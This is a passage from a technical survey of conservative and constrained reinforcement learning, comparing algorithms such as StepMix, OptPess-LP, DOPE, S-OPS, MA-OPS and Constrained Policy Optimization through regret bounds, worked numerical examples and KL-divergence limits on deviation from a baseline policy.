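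$$\rho = \frac{\underline{V}_h - L}{\underline{V}_h - \underline{V}_{h-1}}.$$

Take a three-step task with the same baseline and floor as before, and suppose the lower bounds come out as follows:

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 9.8 |
| 2 | baseline | baseline | optimistic | 9.4 |
| 1 | baseline | optimistic | optimistic | 7.4 |
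| 0 | optimistic | optimistic | optimistic | 3.0 |

Of the candidates that pass, candidate 2 follows the baseline for the fewest steps. StepMix mixes it with candidate 1, which gets a weight of (9.4 − 9)/(9.4 − 7.4) = 0.2. The resulting policy follows the baseline at step 1, takes the optimistic action with probability 0.2 at step 2, and follows the optimistic policy at step 3. Its lower bound is 0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 9, which equals the floor.

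Because neighbouring candidates differ at only one step, the expected reward of their mixture is the weighted average of their expected rewards. This would generally not be true of two policies mixed at every step. Exploration tends to begin near the end of the episode, when little reward is still at stake, and moves towards the start as the estimates improve.

The guarantee still averages over a random choice between two policies. In one episode out of five, the learner in this example follows candidate 1, whose expected reward might be as low as 7.4. Li, Huang and colleagues call StepMix more conservative than their companion algorithm EpsMix, which draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy for the whole episode. The two algorithms differ only in degree, because StepMix would behave exactly the same if it made its random choice before the episode. Its advantage is that the two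 policies it chooses between are more alike than those in EpsMix.

### The price of the floor

Write Δ for the gap V_r(π*) − V_r(π_b), which equals M − m. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds that Li, Huang and colleagues compare are:

| Method | What must stay above the floor | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | nothing | √(H³SAK) |
| Budget-Exploration | running total | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/(mM) |
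| StepMix | every policy's expected reward | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/m² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | running total | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ/(mM) |
| DOPE | every policy, for any cost | (1/m)·√(H⁶S²AK) |

The second and fourth rows come from *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Yang, Wu and colleagues calculated how much budget a learner needs to collect by running the baseline.

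A rough calculation reproduces both added terms. Over n exploratory episodes, the learner's confidence bounds have a total width of about c√n, with c² of order H³SA. These episodes are guaranteed to earn, in total, at least nM − c√n more than the floor requires. This lower bound falls to −c²/(4M) before rising again. Each baseline episode earns m more than the floor requires, so c²/(4mM) of them make up the largest possible shortfall, and each one loses Δ in reward.

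StepMix can't carry over surplus reward from earlier episodes, so it has to stay closer to the baseline whenever its uncertainty about a candidate is larger than m. This can happen in at most about c²/m² episodes, because the uncertainties over n such episodes add up to more than nm but can't exceed c√n. Each of these episodes again loses roughly Δ.

Both counts are finite because a reward floor doesn't conflict with maximizing reward. The best policy's reward is M above the floor, so once the estimates are good enough, the optimistic policy passes the test and the constraint no longer restricts the learner. This is why the constraint adds a term to the regret rather than multiplying it. With a general cost, the best permitted policy often uses the whole budget, as the warehouse cart's does at 0.40. The learner then has to stay below the budget by the width of its uncertainty in every episode,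 and the lost reward accumulates at the same √K rate as the widths, scaled up when m is small. Li, Huang and colleagues attribute DOPE's weaker bound to its use of linear programming, but this conflict between reward and cost would remain with a better algorithm for computing the policy.

They also say their added term matches the lower bound up to a constant. That is true as K grows, but the ratio between the two is M/m, which can be large. Suppose a task has ten states, four actions and ten steps, the baseline earns 5, the floor is 4.5 and the best policy earns 7. The added term is then 64,000 for the running total and 320,000 for StepMix. The full theorem for StepMix has two more terms, H³S²A and H³S²AΔ/m, which are left out of the comparison and together come to 2 million here. Always running the baseline would lose 2 per episode. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, StepMix's bound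 improves on that only after about 1.3 million episodes, compared with 56,000 for the running total and 400 million for DOPE.

### StepMix in experiments

In practice, algorithms can perform much better than such bounds, but the evidence comes from very small problems. In the first experiment, Li, Huang and colleagues generated random tasks with five states, five actions and three steps, and ran each algorithm ten times. StepMix and EpsMix never fell below the floor in any setting and converged to the best policy. An unconstrained learner also converged, but fell below the floor in early episodes. Raising the floor delayed the two conservative algorithms because they followed the baseline for longer.

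The second experiment had four states, two actions and three steps. The reward floor was rewritten as a cost budget so that methods for general costs could be included. None of the four algorithms exceeded the budget. DOPE was the first to depart from the baseline but ended with much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. The zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues ran the baseline throughout.

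The authors also replaced the given baseline with one learned from recorded episodes. Their theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/m̄² episodes, where m̄ is half the margin of the policy that produced the data. With their floor of 2.2 and a maximum possible reward of 3, this is at least 38,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They used 5,000 and 8,000 episodes and report no significant loss of performance, so such small tasks may need less data than the theorem requires.

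### Later extensions

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee than a per-episode floor on performance. With high probability, performance stays close to that of existing knowledge at every step of every episode. This guarantee requires extra assumptions about the environment.

More recent work has mostly returned to bandits. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a minimum expected reward for every round. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the total expected loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows logarithmically, so the average loss permitted per round shrinks towards zero.

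*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies learners that show a user two items and observe only which one the user prefers. The usual budget can fail here because comparisons reveal differences in quality but not its overall level, so a lower bound on total reward may stay loose however much data arrives. The paper gives a case where CLUCB's test leads to regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It instead scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences in quality. When the budget runs out, the learner shows the baseline item next to an informative alternative, because showing it next to itself would teach the learner nothing.

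In simulations of 10,000 rounds with a required ratio of 95%, an unconstrained learner's running score fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the requirement for about 100 rounds. The conservative version's score never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. These results don't test the theorem directly, because the authors tuned the confidence widths to a small fraction of their theoretical size. The constraint also counts only the better item of each pair, so the user may still see a poor item beside it. The authors list reinforcement learning from preferences and a floor for every round as open problems.

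### Harm that the reward leaves out

Li, Huang and colleagues argue that reward should not fall below a floor in any episode, and give the example of a robot that should not damage itself while it learns to walk. The floor helps prevent damage only if damage lowers the reward, and even then it limits only the average.

In the warehouse cart example, a reward floor doesn't keep damage within budget. Driving slowly earns 0.40, so a 90% floor is 0.36. Driving fast earns 0.50, which meets the floor, but its expected damage of 0.60 exceeds the budget of 0.40. A conservative learner would end up driving fast on every trip because that earns the most. A policy that always stands still does no damage, but its reward is below the floor.

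The designer could subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. With a penalty of 0.25 per unit of damage, driving slowly is worth 0.375 and driving fast 0.35. Fast driving is now the worse choice but still clears the new floor of about 0.34, so the learner may drive fast on every trip while it explores. The penalty has to exceed about 0.27 before the floor excludes this. Even with a high penalty, an action with enough reward could make up for any amount of harm. A separate cost with its own budget prevents this, but it may also rule out the policy that earns the most reward. StepMix's loss of reward was a one-off because that policy was always allowed.

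## Keeping every policy's expected cost within the budget

The best policy within a cost budget B often has an expected cost of exactly B. The learner therefore has to approach this limit from below, running only policies whose expected cost is at most B.

There are two main designs. OptPess-LP and its successors run only the baseline until they have enough data, then run only policies that pass a pessimistic cost test. S-OPS and CSTRL explore from the first episode by choosing at random between the baseline and a policy that may exceed the budget.

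### Baseline first, then the best policy that passes

OptPess-LP is the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues. It takes as inputs the baseline and its expected cost, c. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It averages the rewards and costs observed so far for each action in each state at each step, and estimates the dynamics by counting.
2. It adds the cost width, multiplied by 1 + HS, to every average cost. This gives the pessimistic costs.
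3. It computes the baseline's expected cost from these pessimistic figures. If the result is at least (B + c)/2, it runs the baseline.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic expected cost is at most B, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The learner already knows that the baseline costs c, so the test in step 3 is a check on the data. Suppose that B = 10 and c = 2, so the midpoint is 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is still 6 or more, the widths are too large to judge other policies usefully. Once the estimate drops below 6, more than 4 units of the budget are free for actions whose cost is less certain. If the learner waited only until the estimate fell to 10, the baseline might be the only policy whose pessimistic estimate was within the budget.

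Step 4 is a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities. The number of variables is proportional to SAH. The solution may randomise between actions within a state, as the warehouse cart does between fast and slow driving.

In ordinary optimistic learning, the best policy is always available, and its estimated reward is at least its true reward. Here the best permitted policy, π*, may fail the cost test for a long time, because its true cost is close to B and its pessimistic cost is higher. A mixture of π* and the baseline does pass, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the reward bonus by a term proportional to H/m, which makes the mixture's optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of π*.

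The enlarged bonus can be far larger than the reward it is added to. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, m = 1, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm multiplies the basic width by 101 for costs and by 4,141 for rewards. Even after an action has been tried 10,000 times, the bonus adds about 200 to a reward that can't exceed 1. At that stage, the ranking of policies depends far more on the uncertainty about them than on their rewards.

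The regret bound is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3}{m}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{m,\,m^2\}}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithms as well as constants. The factor 1/m in the leading term comes from the mixture. If π* costs exactly B and its pessimistic cost is B + e, the learner must replace a share e/(m + e) of it with the baseline to pass the test. With B = 10, c = 2 and e = 0.5, that share is about 6%. With c = 9.5 it is 50%. For small e the share is roughly e/m, and since the widths over K episodes add up to something of order √K, the lost reward is of order √K/m.

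### Tighter estimates and larger problems

Most later work on this design has focused on making the cost corrections smaller. A large correction is safe but excludes good policies, so any reduction in its size directly lowers regret.

DOPE, from 2022, removed a factor of √S from the regret bound, where S is the number of states. OptPess-LP uses the same margin of error for every possible next state and adds up all S margins. DOPE's margins shrink with the square root of each next state's probability. If 100 next states are equally likely, each of DOPE's margins is a tenth of OptPess-LP's, so they add up to 10 times a single OptPess-LP margin instead of 100 times.

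Yu and colleagues, who developed DOPE+, found a gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the correction never grow, but it can grow when the learner first observes a rare transition. They close the gap with a slightly larger correction that only shrinks. They also remove a factor of √H. DOPE's analysis allows for a mistake about the next state to change the remaining cost by as much as H at every step. But the total cost of an episode is at most H, so the outcome can't be that uncertain at every step. Over an episode, the variances of the remaining cost sum to at most 2H², rather than the H³ given by the cruder argument.

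The table shows how these changes affect the leading terms in a task with ten states, four actions, ten steps and m = 1.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Value for K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/m | 63 million |
| DOPE | H³√(S²AK)/m | 20 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·√(S²AK)/m | 6.3 million |

A learner that collected no reward in a million episodes would have a regret of at most 10 million, so only the last of these figures is informative. Even that figure understates the DOPE+ bound, which has a second term of order H⁵S³A/m², or 400 million here. The initial baseline phase lasts on the order of H³S²A/m² episodes, or 400,000 in this task.

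Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE in a task with three states and 30 steps. Over 200,000 episodes, averaged across five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm went over budget. The experiment must have used much smaller constants than the printed theorem, so it doesn't test the theorem as printed. The theorem's correction includes 10,000H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. Even after 200,000 visits, this term would add more than 100,000 to the estimated cost of every step in this task, and no policy could have passed the cost test.

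All three algorithms solve a linear program that grows with the number of states, so they are impractical for problems with millions of states. OPSE-LCMDP, the method of Kitamura and colleagues, replaces the table of states with d known features. It assumes that the probability of each next state is a linear function of the features of the current state and action. It also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, so it only has to learn the transition probabilities.

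Instead of a linear program, OPSE-LCMDP scores each action by its optimistic reward plus λ times a pessimistic safety value, and picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm looks for a small λ whose policy passes the cost test:

- If the policy with the largest λ fails, it runs the baseline.
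- If the policy with λ = 0 passes, it runs that one.
- Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and a value that passes, and finally runs the policy at the passing end.

The estimated safety can be extremely sensitive to λ, and Kitamura and colleagues bound its slope only by a quantity of order (KH)^H. But each halving of the search range for λ doubles the precision, so the number of halvings needed is only roughly proportional to H. The best earlier algorithm for this setting took time of order K^H, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten steps and 10,000 episodes, and it still violated the constraint.

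OPSE-LCMDP runs the baseline in on the order of d³H⁴/m² episodes, up to logarithmic factors in K. The leading term of its regret bound is √(d⁵H⁸K)/m. This bound is poor when there are few states. In the ten-state task, for example, giving each state-action pair its own feature makes d = 40 and the leading term about 100 billion. The method is worthwhile only when a few features describe very many states.

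### A draw before each episode

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, has no initial baseline phase. It also allows rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, though the costs must still have fixed averages. Its regret is measured against the best single policy in hindsight.

Before each episode, S-OPS updates an exploratory policy, shifting it towards actions that have earned more. The update keeps the policy within the budget according to the *optimistic* cost estimates, which are averages minus their widths. The true cost may therefore be well over the budget. To deal with this, the algorithm computes w, the highest expected cost that the exploratory policy could have given the data, capped at H. Then it makes a random draw. With probability λ it runs the baseline for the whole episode, and otherwise it runs the exploratory policy for the whole episode. (This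 λ has nothing to do with the weight in OPSE-LCMDP.)

The probability follows from the constraint. The expected cost, with the draw included, is at most λc + (1 − λ)w, and this has to be no more than B:

$$\lambda c + (1-\lambda)w \le B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda \ge \frac{w-B}{w-c}.$$

S-OPS uses the smallest λ that satisfies this, or zero if w is already within the budget. With several constraints, it finds this λ for each one and uses the largest.

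Suppose an episode has 40 steps, B = 10 and c = 2. In the first episode the learner knows nothing about the exploratory policy, so w = 40 and

$$\lambda = \frac{40-10}{40-2} \approx 0.79.$$

The baseline runs with probability 0.79, so the expected cost is at most 0.79 × 2 + 0.21 × 40 ≈ 10. Each baseline episode leaves 8 units of the budget unused and each exploratory episode may exceed the budget by 30, so the learner needs 30/8 = 3.75 baseline episodes for each exploratory one.

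If w is the true cost, the exploratory 21% of episodes cost 40 on average, four times the budget. If the true cost is 12, the overall expected cost is only 4.1 and most of the caution was unnecessary. As w comes down, exploration becomes more frequent:

| Bound on the exploratory policy's cost, w | Baseline | Exploratory policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79% | 21% |
| 20 | 56% | 44% |
| 12 | 20% | 80% |
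| 10 or less | 0% | 100% |

The optimistic test eventually rejects a policy that really costs 40, but this can take a while. Suppose the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions every time, at a cost of 1 per step. With ten states, four actions, K = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and the widths of Stradi and colleagues, the test rejects it only after about 140 exploratory episodes, each costing 40. About 525 baseline episodes offset them, keeping the average cost at 10 throughout.

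CSTRL, the October 2026 algorithm of Li and colleagues, uses the same draw for tasks with several competing objectives, such as speed and energy use. The user states how much each objective matters. In each round, the algorithm runs a main policy plus one auxiliary policy per objective, to estimate how well the agent could do on that objective alone within the budget. Each policy gets its own draw, so with three objectives, 10,000 rounds take 40,000 episodes. A second version explores once without a stated preference and can then compute a policy for any preference the user gives later.

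EpsMix, the companion to StepMix, uses such a draw to enforce a minimum reward. Li, Huang and colleagues prove regret bounds of the same order for both algorithms, so the draw itself doesn't multiply the regret by 1/m.

### Which policy the guarantee covers

In all of these theorems, the policy includes the draw. The expected cost in the example is 10 before the draw and either 2 or 40 after it, and the learner has access to the resulting value before the episode begins.

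In CSTRL's safety theorem, Li and colleagues claim zero violation for "every executed policy", and their algorithm defines the executed policy as the one the draw selects. Taken literally, the claim is false, because the first draw may select a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and nothing ensures that such a policy meets the budget. The calculation does show that the expected cost is within the budget when averaged over the draw between the two policies.

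OptPess-LP makes no such draw, but its guarantee is no stronger. For any random choice between two policies at the start of an episode, some policy that randomises at each step has exactly the same expected reward and cost. In each state, it takes the exploratory policy's action with the probability that the exploratory policy is in control, given only that state. Kitamura and colleagues use this equivalence in their proof, though their algorithm never has to compute such a policy. OptPess-LP can therefore choose policies with the same expected reward and cost as those S-OPS gets from its draw.

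The two forms can still distribute the cost over episodes very differently. In the 40-step example, suppose that each exploratory action costs 1, each baseline action costs 0.05, and neither affects later states. With one draw per episode, 21% of episodes cost 40 and the rest cost 2. With a separate draw at each step, the average is still 10 and almost no episode costs as much as 20, but nearly half of all episodes exceed the budget by a small amount. Separate draws are better if only a large total does damage, and a single draw is better if any excess does.

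Even if a policy makes no random choices, its cost can vary just as much between episodes when the environment is random, for example if a robot's usual shortcut is sometimes blocked. The cost test in OptPess-LP uses only the mean cost, so it doesn't exclude a policy because of this variation.

When S-OPS draws the exploratory policy, an operator can find out before the episode starts, and could add a human supervisor or postpone the run until the area is empty. A step-by-step mixture gives no such warning. But knowing the draw also makes the guarantee harder to defend to anyone affected by that episode. A passenger who boards after S-OPS has drawn the exploratory policy gets no benefit from the low-cost episodes that other passengers had.

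### When averaging over the draw is reasonable

For a shared resource, such as fuel from a common depot, averaging over the draw is right because only the total matters. Kitamura and colleagues argue for a limit on the whole episode instead of on each step, pointing out that a drone may use a lot of power briefly but must not drain its battery completely. However, a drone that can't recharge in flight needs a limit on the realised cost of each episode, which their algorithm doesn't provide.

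The other argument for the draw is that, as Li and colleagues note, a learner that runs only policies already known to be safe may never collect enough data to find the best permitted one. With the slow cart, for example, no number of slow trips would show the cost of driving fast.

OptPess-LP also tries unfamiliar actions after its baseline phase, but very sparingly. In the task with ten states, four actions and ten steps, its formula adds 487 to the estimated cost of an untried action. If m = 1 and the learner has only just passed the midpoint, it has a spare budget of 0.5 and can give that action a probability of about 0.1%. S-OPS caps its estimate at an episode's largest possible cost, 10. With B = 5, it runs the exploratory policy with a probability of 17% in its first episode. OptPess-LP can't easily adopt the same cap, because a policy's estimated cost would no longer be a weighted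 sum and the problem would no longer be a linear program.

This argument shows that the learner needs data from outside the baseline's usual behaviour, but not that the data must come from episodes that may cost four times the budget. A simulator, recorded data, or exploration under closer supervision might supply some of it. If none of these is available, the choice is between accepting the risk in some episodes and staying with the baseline.

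At the end, CSTRL returns a single policy that randomises at each step and whose visit frequencies are the average over all the policies it ran. The printed formula for this average contains the true dynamics, which the learner doesn't know. A user could avoid the problem by picking a past round at random and repeating that round's draw, which gives the same expected rewards and costs.

### The price of a small margin

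The margin enters the bounds for the draw differently from those for OptPess-LP. Stradi and colleagues originally proved a regret of order √K/m² for S-OPS when m is below 1. CSTRL's bound on how far the returned policy falls short of the best one has a similar factor of H²/m².

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, showed that the square is unnecessary for S-OPS. Rearranging the formula for λ gives

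$$\lambda m = (1-\lambda)(w-B).$$

The left side is the part of the budget the baseline leaves unused, and the right side is the amount by which the exploratory policy may exceed the budget, each weighted by how often the policy runs. The original proof treated the excess w − B and the probability 1 − λ separately, assuming the worst case of each. Zuo and Stradi analyze them together. An exploratory policy with a large w seldom runs, and when it does, it yields data that bring w down. The weighted excess therefore adds up to order √K, and the time spent on the baseline to order √K/m. Because CSTRL uses the same draw, its squared factor may also be an artifact of the proof, but Li and colleagues don't show this.

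Even √K/m is large if the given baseline only just meets the budget. Yet another policy might meet it comfortably, so that the largest margin M is much greater than m. MA-OPS, the new algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, looks for such a policy first. During the search it keeps two estimates:

- an optimistic estimate of M, which is the largest margin that any policy could have given the data
- a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is currently testing.

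During its search, MA-OPS chooses between the tested policy and the original baseline using the same kind of random draw as S-OPS, which keeps it within the expected-cost budget. The search ends when the tested policy's pessimistic margin, or the baseline's own margin, is at least half the optimistic estimate of M. The policy that meets this condition must have a margin of at least M/2, and MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline.

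The search takes on the order of 1/(mM) episodes, of which about 1/M² are exploratory. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm finds such a policy without starting from a baseline, but it violates the constraint during the search, and their bound on the length of that search is of order 1/M⁴.

The total regret of MA-OPS, showing only the dependence on K and the two margins, is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{K}}{M} + \frac{1}{mM}\right).$$

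Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. They prove this lower bound for M up to 1/8, using one-step tasks with three actions.

The first term of the lower bound comes from the learner's uncertainty about whether an action is within the budget. If one action earns much more than the others and its expected cost is either B or B + 1/√K, the learner can't reliably tell which in K episodes. It must therefore act as if the cost were the higher one and run a safe alternative in about 1/(M√K) of its episodes. With K = 1,000,000 and M = 0.1, that is 1% of episodes. If the cost is in fact B, the learner gave up reward unnecessarily in those √K/M = 10,000 episodes.

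This argument does not require rewards to change between episodes, so it seems to show that a safe learner cannot entirely avoid dividing √K by the margin even when rewards are fixed. Kitamura and colleagues had left that question open.

The second term comes from starting with a weak baseline. For example, the learner may have two untested actions, one with the large margin M and one over budget, without knowing which is which. A policy that is safe whichever action is over budget can give the two actions a total probability of only about m/M. Each try yields information of order M², so an episode yields about mM on average. The learner thus needs about 1/(mM) episodes to tell the actions apart, and until then it mostly has to run the baseline.

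For m = 0.1, M = 1 and K = 1,000,000, with constants omitted, the two bounds are:

| Method | Formula | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS with the given baseline | √K/m | 10,000 |
| MA-OPS | √K/M + 1/(mM) | 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 |

Finding a better baseline first reduces the bound by a factor of about ten, and the search adds almost nothing to it. (The upper bound applies to this example, but the lower bound does not, because M = 1.) If no policy has a much larger margin than the baseline, the search does not help.

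The bound on the length of the search also contains the omitted factor H⁴S²A. In the task with ten states, four actions and ten steps, this raises the bound to 40 million episodes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will finish within the million. The result identifies the right dependence on the two margins, but it is little help in estimating how long a real learner would take. Zuo and Stradi report no experiments that would help with that estimate.

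None of these methods can explore when the budget is zero, because that leaves no margin. S-OPS and OptPess-LP would both run the baseline in every episode.

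## Limiting the distance from the baseline policy

The methods so far accept or reject a policy by estimating its cost. A learner can also stay safe, even before it has any cost data, by behaving almost as the baseline does. If the baseline seldom does harm, the learner then can't do much more harm than the baseline. How much more it can do depends on how it measures the difference between the two policies.

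### Two measures of distance

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the baseline takes a risky action with probability 1% and the learner takes it with probability 3%, the distance is at least 0.02.

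The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With the learner as P and the baseline as Q, it is about 0.013 in this example. The order matters, because swapping the two gives 0.009. Pinsker's inequality connects the measures:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}.$$

It can be loose. Here it gives an upper limit of 0.08 for a distance that is really 0.02.

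### How far the expected cost can move

Suppose that in every state the learner's action probabilities are within total variation distance β of the baseline's. Imagine running both policies side by side, with the same luck wherever possible. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most β, so by step h they have parted with probability at most hβ. Once they have parted, each step may cost up to 1 more. Adding this up over the episode gives

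$$|V_c(\pi) - V_c(\pi_b)| \le \beta\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

The limit grows with the square of the horizon because a longer episode has more steps at which the policy can make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more later steps.

Some tasks come close to this worst case. For example, a robot might follow a narrow path that the baseline never steps off. The learner steps off with probability 1% at each step, and once off, it can't get back. The step that takes it off and every step after that have a cost of 1 each.

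| Steps, H | Chance of leaving the path | Expected cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 901 | 5,005 |

In the longest task, the bound is five times the largest possible cost, but the real cost is terrible too.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a more detailed version for tasks with a discount factor γ. If π_k is the current policy and π a possible successor, then

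$$V_c(\pi) - V_c(\pi_k) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_k)(s)\bigr].$$

The advantage A_c(s,a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following π_k, compared with following π_k from s. The learner can estimate the first term from data that π_k has collected. But this estimate assumes that π visits the same states as π_k, and the second term bounds the resulting error. In that term, ε is the largest absolute value of π's average advantage in any state. The horizon H corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), so the squared factor is the H² from before. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps and the second term multiplies the distance by 19,800ε.

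This is a practical difficulty for long tasks. *Average-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that many algorithms for discounted problems fail when γ is too close to 1, and develops a method for long-run average costs instead.

### What closeness means for a single episode

Both bounds concern expected cost. To limit the probability of a bad episode, the learner has to compare distributions over whole episodes. Write P_π for the distribution of episodes under policy π, and P_b for the baseline's. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which don't. In the ratio P_π/P_b the transition probabilities cancel, which leaves

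$$D_{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_b) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s_h)\,\|\,\pi_b(\cdot|s_h)\bigr)\right].$$

The divergence from the baseline policy over an episode is the sum of the divergences at its steps, averaged over the episodes that the learner produces. The learner can limit this total without knowing the dynamics by limiting the divergence in each state. In a 100-step task, a divergence of at most 0.0002 in every state guarantees a total of at most 0.02.

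Now sort all possible episodes into those that violate the safety requirement, for instance by costing more than B, and those that don't. Let q be the probability that a baseline episode violates and p the probability that a learner's episode does. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so if D is the limit on the divergence over whole episodes,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le D.$$

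Suppose the baseline violates in 0.1% of episodes and D = 0.02. The left side is zero at p = 0.001 and increases from there, so the largest permitted p is where it reaches 0.02. At p = 1% it is 0.0141, which leaves room for more. At p = 1.24% the two terms are

$$0.0124\,\ln\frac{0.0124}{0.001} \approx 0.0312, \qquad 0.9876\,\ln\frac{0.9876}{0.999} \approx -0.0113,$$

which add up to 0.0199. At p = 1.3% the sum is 0.0214, which is too much. The learner may therefore violate in about 1.2% of episodes, twelve times as often as the baseline.

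A learner can reach this figure in a one-step task where one action always violates the constraint and the others never do. It only has to raise the probability of that action from 0.1% to 1.24% and scale down the other probabilities in proportion. The increase may be smaller in tasks where violations depend on chance events outside the policy's control.

With the same limit of 0.02, the possible increase depends heavily on how rare violations were to begin with:

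| Baseline's violation rate | Learner's highest possible rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 3.6% | 3.6 times |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 times |
| 0.01% | 0.63% | 63 times |
| 0 | 0 | none |

KL divergence weights each ratio by the learner's own probability, so multiplying a tiny probability adds little to it. To keep the learner in the third row below 0.2%, the limit would have to be about 0.0004, some fifty times smaller. (Pinsker's inequality is no help with rare events. At a divergence of 0.02, it would show only that the violation rate stays below 10.1%.)

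The last row holds for any finite divergence. If p were positive and q zero, the ratio p/q would be infinite, and so would the divergence. So if every baseline episode costs at most B, every episode of a learner with finite divergence from the baseline also costs at most B. The learner therefore meets the strictest form of realised-cost constraint without needing any cost data.

The guarantee is useful when the baseline chooses at random among actions that are all safe, but few baselines do. A deterministic rule-based controller has an infinite divergence from any policy that ever departs from it, so the learner could change nothing. Many neural-network policies draw steering angles or motor forces from a normal distribution, which gives every value some probability, so there may be no action that they rule out.

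How often the learned policy can violate the constraint also depends on the direction of the divergence. If the learner limits D_KL(P_b‖P_π) to 0.02 instead of limiting D_KL(P_π‖P_b), its policy can violate the constraint in about 2% of episodes even if the baseline never does. The limit then requires only that −ln(1 − p) ≤ 0.02, where p is the learned policy's probability of a violation in an episode.

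Keeping the policy close to the baseline over whole episodes also limits the expected cost, which can rise by at most H times the total variation distance. In the earlier 40-step example, with a budget of 10 and a baseline that costs 2, a distance of up to 8/40 = 0.2 keeps the expected cost within budget. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.08 over the episode ensures this. The learner can use this rule from the first episode, but it allows an average divergence of only 0.002 per step. Methods that find much better policies have to move further from the baseline, and then they need cost estimates.

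### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues built on their bound, trains neural-network policies with thousands of parameters. In each update it does the following:

1. It runs the current policy π_k and estimates the advantages for reward and cost.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is at most B and whose average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ.
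3. Because it finds this policy with approximate formulas, it then shortens the step until the sampled data agree that the constraints hold.
4. If no policy meets both limits, it takes a step that only reduces cost.

The limit on distance keeps the estimates in step 2 trustworthy. If π_k is within budget, the next policy's expected cost exceeds B by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

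With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the excess cost is 1,400ε. The largest possible discounted cost is 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 when ε = 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Achiam and colleagues describe a version of the update that would never exceed the budget if its estimates were exact, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

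CPO measures distance from its latest policy, π_k, rather than from the initial one, so small steps can add up. In a one-step task with two actions, a policy that initially chooses the risky action 1% of the time can reach 99% in about 20 updates with a divergence limit of δ = 0.01 per update. Only the cost constraint can prevent this, so safety depends on the cost estimates throughout training. The limit also applies only to the average divergence over the states that π_k visits, so in a state that makes up 0.1% of those visits, the divergence could be as high as 10.

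In the experiments, simulated robots either earned reward for running in a wide circle while having to stay inside a narrower safe area, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to its limit. A method that gradually adjusted a penalty often went over the limit or stayed too far below it. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on the penalty's size. For a four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

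Most of these runs constrained a cautious cost, which added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This extra caution made up for nearly all the approximation error. But the results are averages, so they don't show how often single episodes exceeded the limit.

### A constraint at each state

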